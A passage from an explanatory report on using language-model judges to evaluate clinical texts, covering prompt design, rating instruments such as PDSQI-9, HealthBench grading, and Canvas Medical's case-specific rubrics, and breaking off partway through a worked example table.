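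Examples may help a judge more than descriptions do. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that adding examples and context improved judges' agreement with people, though the size of the improvement depended on the subject and the model. Pakull and colleagues also found that examples often helped on German clinical texts, while written rules often hurt (discussed in the section on testing). A team can also borrow its scale descriptions from a tested rating instrument, such as PDSQI-9 (covered in the next section), instead of inventing them.

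#### Instructions from experts

A longer prompt can describe a scale and also break a judgment into the parts that experts care about. The clearest comparison comes from oil drilling, where daily reports are as dense with numbers and abbreviations as a clinical note. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues had judges compare generated sentences about drilling with reference sentences, using three kinds of instructions. With the minimal prompt, the judge gave a single score. The second prompt listed eight weighted criteria drawn from expert annotators, and the judge combined them into a score itself. In the third, the judge scored each criterion and ordinary software combined the scores.

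The expert-derived instructions beat the minimal prompt by a wide margin, but only with judges of about 70 billion parameters or more. Smaller judges misapplied the weights. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* also reports that they lost track of numbers and terminology even with the structured prompt. The size of the judges may help explain the Russian result, since none of those six had more than about 33 billion parameters. A hospital that runs a small judge on its own computers should perhaps keep the prompt short, while one with access to a large model has more reason to try a detailed prompt.

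Leaving the arithmetic to software is sensible with any judge, because anyone can then see how the score was calculated. The weights need more thought in medicine. In the drilling prompt, the main operation counts for 50% of the score and miscellaneous details for 6.25%. If a clinical prompt treated a drug's dose as one of the details, a tenfold overdose in a note would lower its score by only about 0.6 points out of 10.

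### Letting software write the prompt

Writing a prompt takes a lot of trial and error, some of which software can do if it has graded examples to learn from. In *WER is Unaware*, two ophthalmologists compared 298 remarks by patients with speech-recognition transcripts of them, and graded the effect of each error as none, minimal or significant. They gave the same grade 79% of the time (a kappa of 0.54), then met to settle their differences.

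A program called GEPA used 218 of these examples to improve the prompt. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded three examples at a time. Whenever Gemini got one wrong, GEPA described the mistake in words, and Gemini proposed new versions of its own prompt. GEPA tested these on another 30 examples, kept several that succeeded on different cases, and repeated the process. On the last 50 examples, which were reserved for testing, the judge reached the kappa of 0.82 mentioned earlier. Because the test set was so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.65 to 0.93.

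GEPA also needs to know how bad each kind of mistake is. The researchers supplied a table of points:

| Clinicians' grade | Judge answers "none" | Judge answers "minimal" | Judge answers "significant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Minimal | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Significant | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The researchers wanted to penalise missed critical errors heavily. Missing a significant error scores 2.7 points less than the right answer, but a false alarm about a harmless one scores 2.2 less, so the difference is modest. The scoring table also rewards hedging. Suppose the judge rates an error as equally likely to be harmless or significant, and rules out "minimal". Answering "none" then earns 0 points on average and "significant" earns 0.25, but "minimal" earns 0.35, so the judge scores best by giving the answer it has ruled out. A table like this defines correctness as much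 as the prompt does, and clinicians should check it.

They should also read the finished prompt, which is easy because it is in plain English. Some of its rules are debatable. It treats a change from "once a day" to "twice a day" as a minor error, which may be true of eye drops but isn't true of many heart drugs. Other rules seem to be based on single training examples, such as one about transcripts that omit a patient's answer on whether they plan to have surgery on the other eye. Those rules would be of little use in a cardiology clinic.

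The prompt also worked less well with other models. Over repeated runs on the same 50 examples, the average kappa was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for GPT-5. Gemini had written the prompt and GEPA had tuned it on Gemini's mistakes, so these scores don't prove that Gemini is the best judge. A hospital that changes its judge model should probably run the optimisation again. The study doesn't report a score for the prompt before optimisation, so it is unknown how much GEPA contributed.

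Improving a prompt without any human grades would be cheaper still. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested one way to do this with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. A model rewrote the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most, to make them clearer. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several raters, but their agreement with human experts didn't change. On the medical conversations in HealthBench, the judges agreed no better with each other, and their agreement with physicians fell slightly, possibly by chance. Clearer wording can lead the judges to read a clause the same way, but that may not be the reading clinicians intended.

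### Criteria that change as people read

The clinicians' standard that the prompt has to capture may not be fixed. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people revise their standards as they grade, and named this *criteria drift*. Nine people who built software with language models each spent up to 40 minutes using a tool for writing automatic checks. Their task was not medical. GPT-3.5 had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets, and the participants had to define what made its output good.

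The participants' criteria drifted in two ways. Some participants saw an unexpected kind of bad output and wanted to add a criterion for it. Others kept a criterion but changed its meaning. Two had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed to meet this requirement, they wanted to apply it only to most entities. Another couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had "#Nike", and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it".

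The researchers describe this as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs and need to grade outputs to find their criteria. They doubt that more time would have solved it, because the criteria depended on the model's outputs and could change again with a new model or prompt. The evidence comes from only nine developers working with tweets, and clinicians start with much firmer ideas about a discharge summary than anyone has about hashtags. But the pack-years example suggests that the same thing happens in medicine. Someone writing rules against invented facts will think of drugs and diagnoses, but will probably think of a rule that a medical term must not add a number only after seeing a note break it.

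Drift doesn't always improve the standard. Adding a rule about quantities does, but changing "every" to "most" may just mean that the participants got used to the model's mistakes. Clinicians who read fifty notes with slightly overstated diagnoses might stop minding them. Writing down the reason for each change and regrading the earlier notes both help to tell improvement from habit. One participant in the tweet study gave outputs bad grades only to be consistent with earlier grades, which made the new grades wrong.

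### Who writes the prompt, and in what order

Several of the people who will use the texts need to help write the judge's instructions. The radiologists whom Borisov and colleagues recruited disagreed about what a summary was for. Those who mostly see cancer patients wanted the number of treatment cycles and the tumour markers, which a radiologist reading screening scans would consider clutter. Some wanted a list of the patient's medications and others didn't. A prompt written by one group would have penalised summaries that suited another. Borisov and colleagues recommend drawing experts from as many groups of users as possible, with a cognitive scientist to keep their disagreements under control.

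Clinicians may not be the best people to draft the judge's instructions. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises teachers. Three developers worked with teaching consultants on the judge's criteria. The consultants tired of repetitive tasks, and they struggled to design criteria because they knew little about AI. Busy physicians would probably find it no easier. Instead, they can grade notes and explain each objection in a sentence. A developer who knows how models misread instructions can then turn the objections into rules for the physicians to correct.

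People should therefore grade some outputs before they write the judge's instructions. In the tweet study, both participants who graded first found it very useful, and one said it had revealed rules that the model's prompt didn't include. A participant who hadn't graded first thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before starting. Case-specific rubrics often begin this way too. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians pick the best and worst of several notes before they write criteria, and a rubric counts as valid only if the judge's scores then reproduce that choice.

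After drafting the instructions, the team has to compare the judge's verdicts with the clinicians' one claim at a time, because an average can hide errors like the pack-years problem. The team then has to find the cause of each disagreement, since the remedy depends on it. If the judge misread the note, a better model or an example may help. If it followed a bad rule, the rule has to change. If the clinicians disagree among themselves, no wording of the instructions will resolve their disagreement.

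The final test needs notes that nobody used while revising the prompt, and preferably clinicians who had no part in writing it. Otherwise the test mostly measures how well the team has fixed the mistakes it already knew about. After the test, the prompt's wording should stay fixed for as long as anyone wants to compare scores, because hallucination rates measured under different rules can't be compared directly. When the hospital changes the rules, or the software that writes its notes, it can still compare scores by having the new judge regrade a sample of the old notes.

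## Rating instruments with fixed criteria

A hospital that doesn't want to write its own criteria can use a set that other clinicians have tested. Medical researchers have long built rating instruments, which are rubrics with fixed criteria whose reliability they check on human raters. To turn an instrument into an LLM judge, a developer puts its criteria and scoring rules into the prompt and gives the judge the same material the human raters had.

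### PDSQI-9

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes PDSQI-9, an instrument for rating summaries that language models write from several clinical notes. Its developers, from the University of Wisconsin, the records company Epic and other institutions, started from PDQI-9, a 2012 instrument for physicians' notes. They dropped two redundant criteria, added one for citations and one for stigmatising language, and changed the rest to catch hallucinations and omissions. A panel of nine, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, revised the wording over three rounds. In the last round, three senior physicians tried the instrument on real cases until they agreed on every definition.

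Eight of the nine criteria have a five-point scale with a description for each point. For thoroughness, a 5 means nothing relevant is missing, a 3 means there is one "pertinent" omission, and a 1 means there are several. An omission is pertinent if the reader would have had to act on the missing information. For example, if a specialist recommends a bone-density scan and expects the family doctor to order it, a summary for the family doctor that omits the recommendation has a pertinent omission. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, omitting it is a lesser fault.

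The Synthesized criterion rewards clinical inference. If the notes mention a high blood sugar reading, a prescription for metformin and a patient who isn't following dietary advice, a good summary can say that the diabetes is poorly controlled because the patient isn't keeping to treatment. A model judge given the literal prompt from the Augnito study would have failed that sentence as a hallucination.

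#### Testing it on physicians

The developers had three models summarise the records of 200 patients, each with three to five notes. Some prompts told the models to make mistakes, so that the summaries would range from good to very bad. Seven physicians trained on shared examples and then completed 779 evaluations, each taking about ten minutes. The table gives two measures of how well the physicians agreed.

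| Criterion | What the rater judges | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Each statement has a correct citation | 0.947 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | No redundancy | 0.911 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | No relevant omissions | 0.793 | 0.421 |
| Organized | The order and grouping help the reader | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| Accurate | No false information | 0.791 | 0.394 |
| Useful | Relevant to this reader, in suitable detail | 0.751 | 0.348 |
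| Synthesized | Findings connected into an overall picture | 0.611 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | Clear language | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| All eight | | 0.867 | 0.575 |

The ninth criterion, stigmatising language, is a yes-or-no question, and the raters were unanimous on 87% of the summaries.

The two columns differ so much mainly because this version of the ICC describes the average score of a group of raters, which is steadier than any one rater's score. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

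*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With five raters, a group reliability of 0.867 corresponds to about 0.57 for a single physician, which is almost the same as Krippendorff's alpha. A hospital that has one physician rate each summary should expect the lower reliability.

The two weakest criteria are probably weak for different reasons. Nearly all the summaries scored 4 or 5 for comprehensibility, which left few differences for the raters to agree on. For Synthesized, the raters first had to decide whether the notes gave any opportunity for synthesis, and they were unanimous about this for only 8.5% of 117 summaries.

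The developers also tested validity, or whether the scores measure what they should. GPT-4o's summaries from clean prompts scored higher than those of two weaker models told to make mistakes. Longer records led to slightly lower scores for organisation, succinctness and thoroughness, as one would expect. These results are reassuring, but the first difference was easy to detect, and neither test shows that a high-scoring summary helps a doctor treat the patient.

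### The instrument as a prompt

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team had language models score summaries with PDSQI-9. They used 160 of the 200 summaries to develop and train the judges and kept 40 for testing. The judges received the notes, the summary, the specialty of the doctor it was for, and the full rubric. Each single judge scored every summary seven times, and the team compared its median score with the physicians' median. The table shows the ICC for most of the judges.

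| Judge | No examples | One to five examples | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.803 | 0.818 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.698 | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.721 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.004 | 0.560 |

The best judge was o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons in text before answering. With five examples, it reached 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). One evaluation took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, compared with 600 seconds and an estimated $50 for a physician. The 0.818 comes from the median of seven runs, so the cost to compare with the physician's is about 35 cents.

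After seeing an example, Llama typically scored summaries three points below the physicians and no longer agreed with them. GPT-4o and Mixtral also did worse with examples, and o3-mini did better, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. A team should therefore test its judge without examples before assuming that they help.

Training improved Llama somewhat. It first learned from the physicians' scores and then from pairs of answers, one with the physicians' median scores and the other with every score a point higher. Llama's scores were typically two points below the physicians' after the first step and level with them after the second, although the researchers had meant the pairs to make the judge less lenient. Mixtral improved very little with the same method, even though its training took 84 hours on two high-end processors.

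Croxford and colleagues also had several judges discuss each summary while another model ran the discussion and decided the final scores. The best of these groups used o3-mini in every role and reached 0.768, at three times the cost of o3-mini alone. In one case, the physicians' median score for organisation was 3, and o3-mini alone also gave a 3 because one event was out of place. In the group, even the judge told to score low accepted the chronological order, and the group's final score was 5. On average, though, the groups were less lenient than o3-mini alone, which usually matched the physicians or scored a point higher. The comparison is a little unfair to the groups, because each ran only once while the single judges benefited from seven runs.

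GPT-4o fell furthest behind o3-mini on Cited, Organized and Synthesized, three criteria that require the judge to consider how the whole summary relates to the notes. GPT-4o gave one summary a 5 for synthesis and praised it for grouping medical themes. The physicians' median score and o3-mini's score were both 2, because the summary listed loosely grouped facts without explaining the acute problem to the emergency doctor who would read it. The study doesn't report the best judge's agreement on each criterion.

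The researchers also tested the approach on 31 lists of diagnoses drawn from another hospital's daily notes. This task had its own rubric and reference diagnoses, so it tested the prompting method more than PDSQI-9. o3-mini again did best, with an ICC of 0.710.

These are good results, and the study's human validation was unusually strong. Only 15 of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed used five or more experts to validate a judge. But the ICC would be lower in a hospital choosing between two good products, because this study included deliberately bad summaries. The coefficient rises with the spread in quality, and a judge can easily tell a summary full of planted errors from a careful one.

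Croxford and colleagues credit much of the success to precise definitions, and advise hospitals to use their prompt unchanged except for removing criteria they don't need. This seems to conflict with the Russian study, in which describing every point on the scale never gave the best overall agreement. The results may differ because PDSQI-9's descriptions often require the rater to count things, such as pertinent omissions, while neighbouring descriptions on the Russian scale overlapped. Nobody has tested PDSQI-9 with its descriptions removed, so this is only a guess.

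### Whole answers or single sentences

Raters using PDSQI-9 judge the whole summary. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters agree more when they judge one sentence at a time. The study used 100 real questions from patients, each with answers from a physician, GPT-4 and a large Llama model. Six physicians rated the answers for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. Each physician rated half of the answers as a whole first and the other half sentence by sentence first, then switched. The agreement figures are values of Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess would use every category equally often.

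| | Whole answer | Single sentences, three-point scale | Sentence ratings combined into pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Finer questions improved ratings of correctness but worsened ratings of relevance. A physician can check the claim that ibuprofen irritates the stomach without reading the rest of the answer, but judging whether the claim is relevant requires knowing what the patient asked and what the other sentences cover.

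Agreement on correctness may have risen mainly because a single sentence is less likely to contain an error than a whole answer. Nearly all the sentences were correct, with average ratings between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. Even if each physician chose 97% of the sentences at random and marked them correct, physicians would agree on about 94% of the sentences, and Randolph's kappa would be about 0.91.

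The scores for the physicians' own answers are better evidence for asking finer questions. These answers, the shortest in the study, scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters had mistaken length for quality. Rating six sentences took almost twice as long as rating the whole answer (460 seconds against 239), but rating three gave similar results in about half the time.

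Agreement on risks was poor with either method, because raters had to think of warnings that weren't there.

When GPT-4o did the same task as a judge, sentence-level instructions with the three-point scale raised its agreement with the physicians on correctness and risks but lowered it on relevance. With pass-or-fail scoring, they lowered agreement on all three. The judge could agree with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with each other. A sensible design would therefore check correctness sentence by sentence and relevance once for the whole answer.

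### Four categories in place of a scale

The Mayo Clinic judge in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* sorts each exchange between a patient and an assistant into one of four categories, rather than scoring its quality. The assistant answers patients' questions about their operations, such as when to stop eating beforehand. The judge first decides whether the assistant is supposed to answer the question. If it is, the judge decides whether the answer was accurate, safe and sufficient. If it isn't, the judge decides whether the assistant properly declined.

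Physicians used the same scheme on 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. Two of them classified each exchange separately and then settled any disagreement. The researchers had refined the judge's prompt on 132 invented questions and didn't change it for the test.

| Physicians' category | Exchanges | Judge chose the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Proper question, good answer | 884 | 94.1% |
| Proper question, bad answer | 324 | 90.7% |
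| Outside question, properly declined | 44 | 95.5% |
| Outside question, answered anyway | 33 | 84.9% |
| All | 1,285 | 93.1% |

Cohen's kappa between the judge and the physicians was 0.852. Among the 1,199 exchanges that both considered proper questions, kappa for whether the answer was good also works out at 0.85, so easy decisions about which questions the assistant should answer don't explain the agreement.

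Closed categories like these are easier to judge than open quality ratings. On a five-point scale, a judge and a physician have to agree on four boundaries, and a judge that is slightly more lenient will often give a different score. Here each question has only one boundary, so most small differences in leniency don't change the rating. Bologna and colleagues merged their five-point ratings into three levels because the finer distinctions added variation without adding useful information. The Mayo prompt also has tie-breaking rules for common borderline cases, such as questions about wounds or insurance, and the judge had approved guidance to compare the answers with. Nobody has rated the same answers both ways, however, so it is unclear how much of the high agreement comes from the categories and how much from the guidance.

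The judge still made errors at the remaining boundary. It rejected answers that the physicians had accepted in 50 exchanges, half of them for lacking specifics, such as the exact timing a patient had asked about. More seriously, it passed 35 of the 357 exchanges that the physicians considered wrongly handled, about one in ten. The categories also don't show how serious an error is, because a vague answer and a dangerous one both count as "bad". The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

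### Giving a human instrument to a model

Validating an instrument on physicians shows that they can use it consistently, but a model may use it differently. Measurement theory has a requirement called invariance, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) defines as an instrument working the same way across raters and items.

Rating instruments can work badly when transferred to language models. In a Swiss hospital study, *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, Gładysz, Fiumedinisi and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 48 notes from simulated consultations with a modified PDQI-9, the older instrument on which PDSQI-9 is based. The median total was above 47 out of 50, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.433. With three raters, alpha can't fall much below −0.5, and it gets that low when each rater gives nearly every note the same score but that score differs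 between raters. The ratings therefore probably reflected differences between the models more than differences between the notes. The prompt described only the ends of the scale, as "terrible" and "excellent", and the models had nothing to check the note against for eight of the ten criteria.

Even a judge that ranks texts well may be too harsh or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 judges on school essays. Their correlations with the reference scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. The PDSQI-9 results show the same problem. Mixtral typically gave scores a point higher than the physicians' scores. Without examples, its ICC was still nearly identical to GPT-4o's (0.733 and 0.730), because that version of the ICC ignores a constant difference. Krippendorff's alpha does count such a difference,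 and Mixtral's alpha was lower than GPT-4o's (0.429 and 0.574).

A judge can also be consistent because it misses changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged and change it when a small edit does. In a clinical note, replacing "no history of stroke" with "has never had a stroke" should not change the verdict, but deleting the "no" should. On general text, judges that scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when they should scored only 0.319 for changing them when they should.

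### What a pooled coefficient can hide

Croxford and colleagues' 0.818 combines scores for different criteria, and pooling can create agreement where there is none. Suppose physicians and a judge rate four summaries on two criteria:

| Summary | Comprehensible, physicians | Comprehensible, judge | Organized, physicians | Organized, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
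| C | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

On each criterion alone the ICC is 0, because the judge's scores are unrelated to the physicians'. Pooling all eight pairs of scores gives an ICC of 0.89, but only because both the judge and the physicians tend to score summaries higher for clarity than for organisation. The real judge surely did better than this, as its reasoning about individual summaries shows. But physicians' median scores in the PDSQI-9 study ranged from 3 for organisation to 5 for accuracy, so differences between criteria may account for some of the 0.818.

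A judge whose overall ratings are close to those of clinicians can still differ from them on most individual criteria. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), five LLM judges and six clinicians rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda on 11 fixed criteria. Claude 4.1 Opus was close to the clinicians over all the criteria together but matched them on only 4 individual criteria, where a match meant an expected score within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale. GPT-5 was too harsh on 8 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8. The best jury matched the clinicians on 5.

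All five judges failed on potential for demographic bias, giving almost every answer a perfect score even though the clinicians found such bias in some. A hospital that looked only at an overall figure would have missed this failure. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from simulated medical teams, therefore recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. The German audit by Pakull and colleagues reports its results by criterion.

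### The same criteria for every patient

Fixed criteria let a hospital compare this month's summaries with last month's, or one department's with another's. But they have to be general to work for every patient. PDSQI-9 can define a pertinent omission, but it can't specify that this patient's summary must mention the bone-density scan. The judge has to work that out from the notes, which is the step where judges of omissions did so badly in the study by DeLucia and colleagues.

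Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those of HealthBench, whose developers found that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria they evaluated. HealthBench's judge only has to mark criteria specific to each conversation as met or not met. The two studies also used different questions and models, so the comparison doesn't prove that specific criteria are better. But a criterion like "recommends a bone-density scan" is much easier to check than one like "thorough", provided that a clinician has written it for that patient.

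## Rubrics written for a single case

In a case-specific rubric, clinicians list what a good note or answer must contain for one patient or question, and the judge only checks the output against each item. This requires much more writing from clinicians than one instrument for all cases. But they write each list only once, and a judge can then apply it to any number of outputs for that case, including those from future models.

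### HealthBench

The best-known collection of such rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, and OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail.

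Each criterion describes something a reply might contain and is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another takes away 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. In the part of HealthBench the paper used, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of criteria had negative points.

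GPT-4.1, the standard grader, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is then

score = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points

Suppose a rubric offers 15 positive points and also includes the warfarin criterion. A reply that earns all 15 but recommends the double dose scores (15 − 8) / 15, or 47%.

HealthBench also groups its criteria by the quality they measure, such as accuracy or completeness, so each quality can be scored separately. Agnoli and colleagues used this grouping to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Where a physician had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made it.

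*RubricRAG* (2026) tested whether criteria this specific help. Judges compared a good answer with a worse one, using human-written rubrics at several levels of detail. They chose the good answer most reliably when the rubric was written for that question. With coarser rubrics, they often marked both answers as meeting the criteria, which produced many ties.

### How well the grader agrees with physicians

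Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 *consensus criteria* recur across conversations. These are more general, such as the requirement that a reply contain no factually incorrect information. OpenAI used them to check the grader because physicians had judged whether particular replies met them.

The measure was *macro F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that uses the same measure, explains that the two verdicts count equally even if one is much more common. If 80% of the criteria are met, a program that always answers "met" has 80% raw agreement. Its F1 is 0.89 for "met" but 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.44.

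GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians' agreement with each other ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. It argues that their disagreement limits how well any grader can do. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the physicians' verdicts and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for the physicians. The grader therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does, although neither figure is high.

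This check covers only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, a small fraction of the total. Specific criteria should usually be easier to grade, but that needs to be tested separately. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, includes such a test. Two physicians judged whether replies from recent models met 911 rubric criteria, and they agreed 75.6% of the time, for a kappa of 0.51. Against the final labels, the open model Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.65 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.645. Reviewers had already settled the physicians' disagreements in those labels, so, as with VeriFact, the comparison somewhat favors the models.

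### Different graders, different scores

The two models agreed with the final labels almost equally well, but Claude was stricter. Its scores for whole replies averaged 19 points below the scores based on those labels, while Qwen's averaged 8 points below.

Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, show how much this affects published HealthBench scores. They had trained a set of open medical models and wanted to grade them with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, instead of GPT-4.1. To compare the graders, they scored replies from gpt-oss-120b, an open model for which OpenAI had published results. The scores below are for that model at its low reasoning setting.

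| Grader | All 5,000 conversations | 1,000 hard conversations | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's run) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma and Qwen graded the same replies, so the 9.4-point gap between them on the full set comes entirely from the graders. On the hard conversations, the gap is nearly 16 points. OpenAI's scores come from a separate run, so the replies may have differed a little. But OpenAI's figure for the high reasoning setting was 57.6, lower than Gemma's for the low setting, so the grader probably explains most of the difference between Gemma's scores and OpenAI's too.

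A gap of 9.4 points is as large as many real improvements. Apertus-70B, the largest model that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained, gained 10 points from its medical training. If a hospital grades a model with Qwen and compares the score with one that another team got from GPT-4.1, it may conclude that one model is better when its grader was only more lenient.

Subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct this. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria for single conversations and stricter on the consensus criteria, so the size and direction of the error depend on the mix of criteria. Gemma also passed the usual check against physicians, with a macro F1 of 0.698 compared with 0.672 for the physicians. That check uses only consensus criteria, so it couldn't detect leniency on the criteria for single conversations. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues therefore compare models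 only when the same grader has scored them, and they don't compare their scores with published ones.

### Longer answers and a newer benchmark

About 70% of HealthBench's criteria add points, so a longer reply has more chances to earn them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter replies. This adjustment lowered GPT-5's score from 63.1 to 57.7.

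The correction matters for the MeditronFO results because the models wrote much longer replies after training. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues subtracted 1.47 points per 500 characters, which cut Apertus-70B's gain from 10 points to 4.6. But 1.47 is the rate OpenAI uses for a different benchmark, HealthBench Professional. Apertus-70B's replies had grown by an average of 1,810 characters, so the rate for HealthBench itself would subtract 10.8 points, which is more than the entire gain.

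HealthBench no longer separates the best models well. GPT-5 scored 57.7 after the length correction, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released about a year later, scored 57.0. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling", meaning that the remaining score differences among top models are weak evidence of their quality. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, on which the same two models scored 46.2 and 60.5.

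OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional in April 2026. Its 525 conversations cover clinicians' use of a chatbot for consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. *HealthBench Professional* describes rubrics that at least three physicians wrote and revised over three phases. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* adds that about a third of the examples come from physicians looking for weaknesses in the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI chose conversations that were difficult for its own models, which may put those models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. But OpenAI also uses the benchmark to measure its progress, so its models may improve faster on this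 test than on others.

### The Canvas Medical study

Canvas Medical, which makes electronic health record software, has applied the method to clinical documentation. Its product Hyperscribe turns the recording of a consultation into entries in the patient's chart, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, 736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic. For each case, two of the twenty participating clinicians independently wrote a rubric, giving 1,646 rubrics with a median of five criteria.

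Each criterion starts with the words "Reward for" and has a positive weight. A language model, called the scoring agent, reads the note and rates how far it satisfies each criterion, from 0 to 1. The score is the weighted sum of these ratings divided by the total weight:

score = 100 × Σ(weight × satisfaction) / Σ(weight)

Before writing a rubric, the clinician compared three to five notes for the case and picked the best and the worst. The scoring agent then used the rubric to score each of those two notes three times. The rubric passed only if the worst note's highest score was below the best note's lowest. If the best note scored 70, 74 and 78 and the worst scored 40, 52 and 71, the rubric would fail because 71 is higher than 70, even though the averages are about 20 points apart.

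The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed this strict rule, and the researchers selected 1,646 of those for the study. With these rubrics, the best note scored a median of 82.9 points more than the worst. The gap is large partly because the researchers had already removed every rubric that couldn't separate the two notes. A hospital that starts writing rubrics should expect to discard or revise nearly half of them.

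A rubric can fail because its criteria are vague or because the scoring agent misreads them. Sometimes the two notes may differ little, and one clinician described the task as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference". Matching the clinician's ranking of these two notes is also easier than matching it on new ones, because the clinician had both notes at hand while writing the rubric. A harder test would have the same clinician rank notes they hadn't seen before and compare that ranking with the rubric's.

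Repeated scoring gave almost identical results, with a median difference of zero between runs, so chance variation in the scoring agent can't explain much of the difference between two versions of Hyperscribe. Consistent scores can still be wrong, however.

The median score rose from 84% for the first version to about 95% for the last three, which used newer language models. Canvas Medical has an interest in this result. It paid for the clinicians' work, four of the nine researchers are employees or contractors who developed Hyperscribe, and the other five helped write the rubrics. Canvas has published its scoring scripts and is releasing the anonymised cases, so others can check the work.

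Reusing rubrics still saves a lot of time. The clinicians spent 919 hours in total. Seven versions with ten notes per case produced 57,610 notes, and reading each note once would have taken about 9,600 hours at ten minutes per note, the time physicians took to rate a summary with PDSQI-9.

### What a weighted sum can hide

Suppose a rubric for one visit has three criteria, and the scoring agent rates three notes as follows.

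| Criterion | Weight | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records the diagnosis and treatment | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Records the follow-up plan | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Records the patient's dangerous penicillin allergy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
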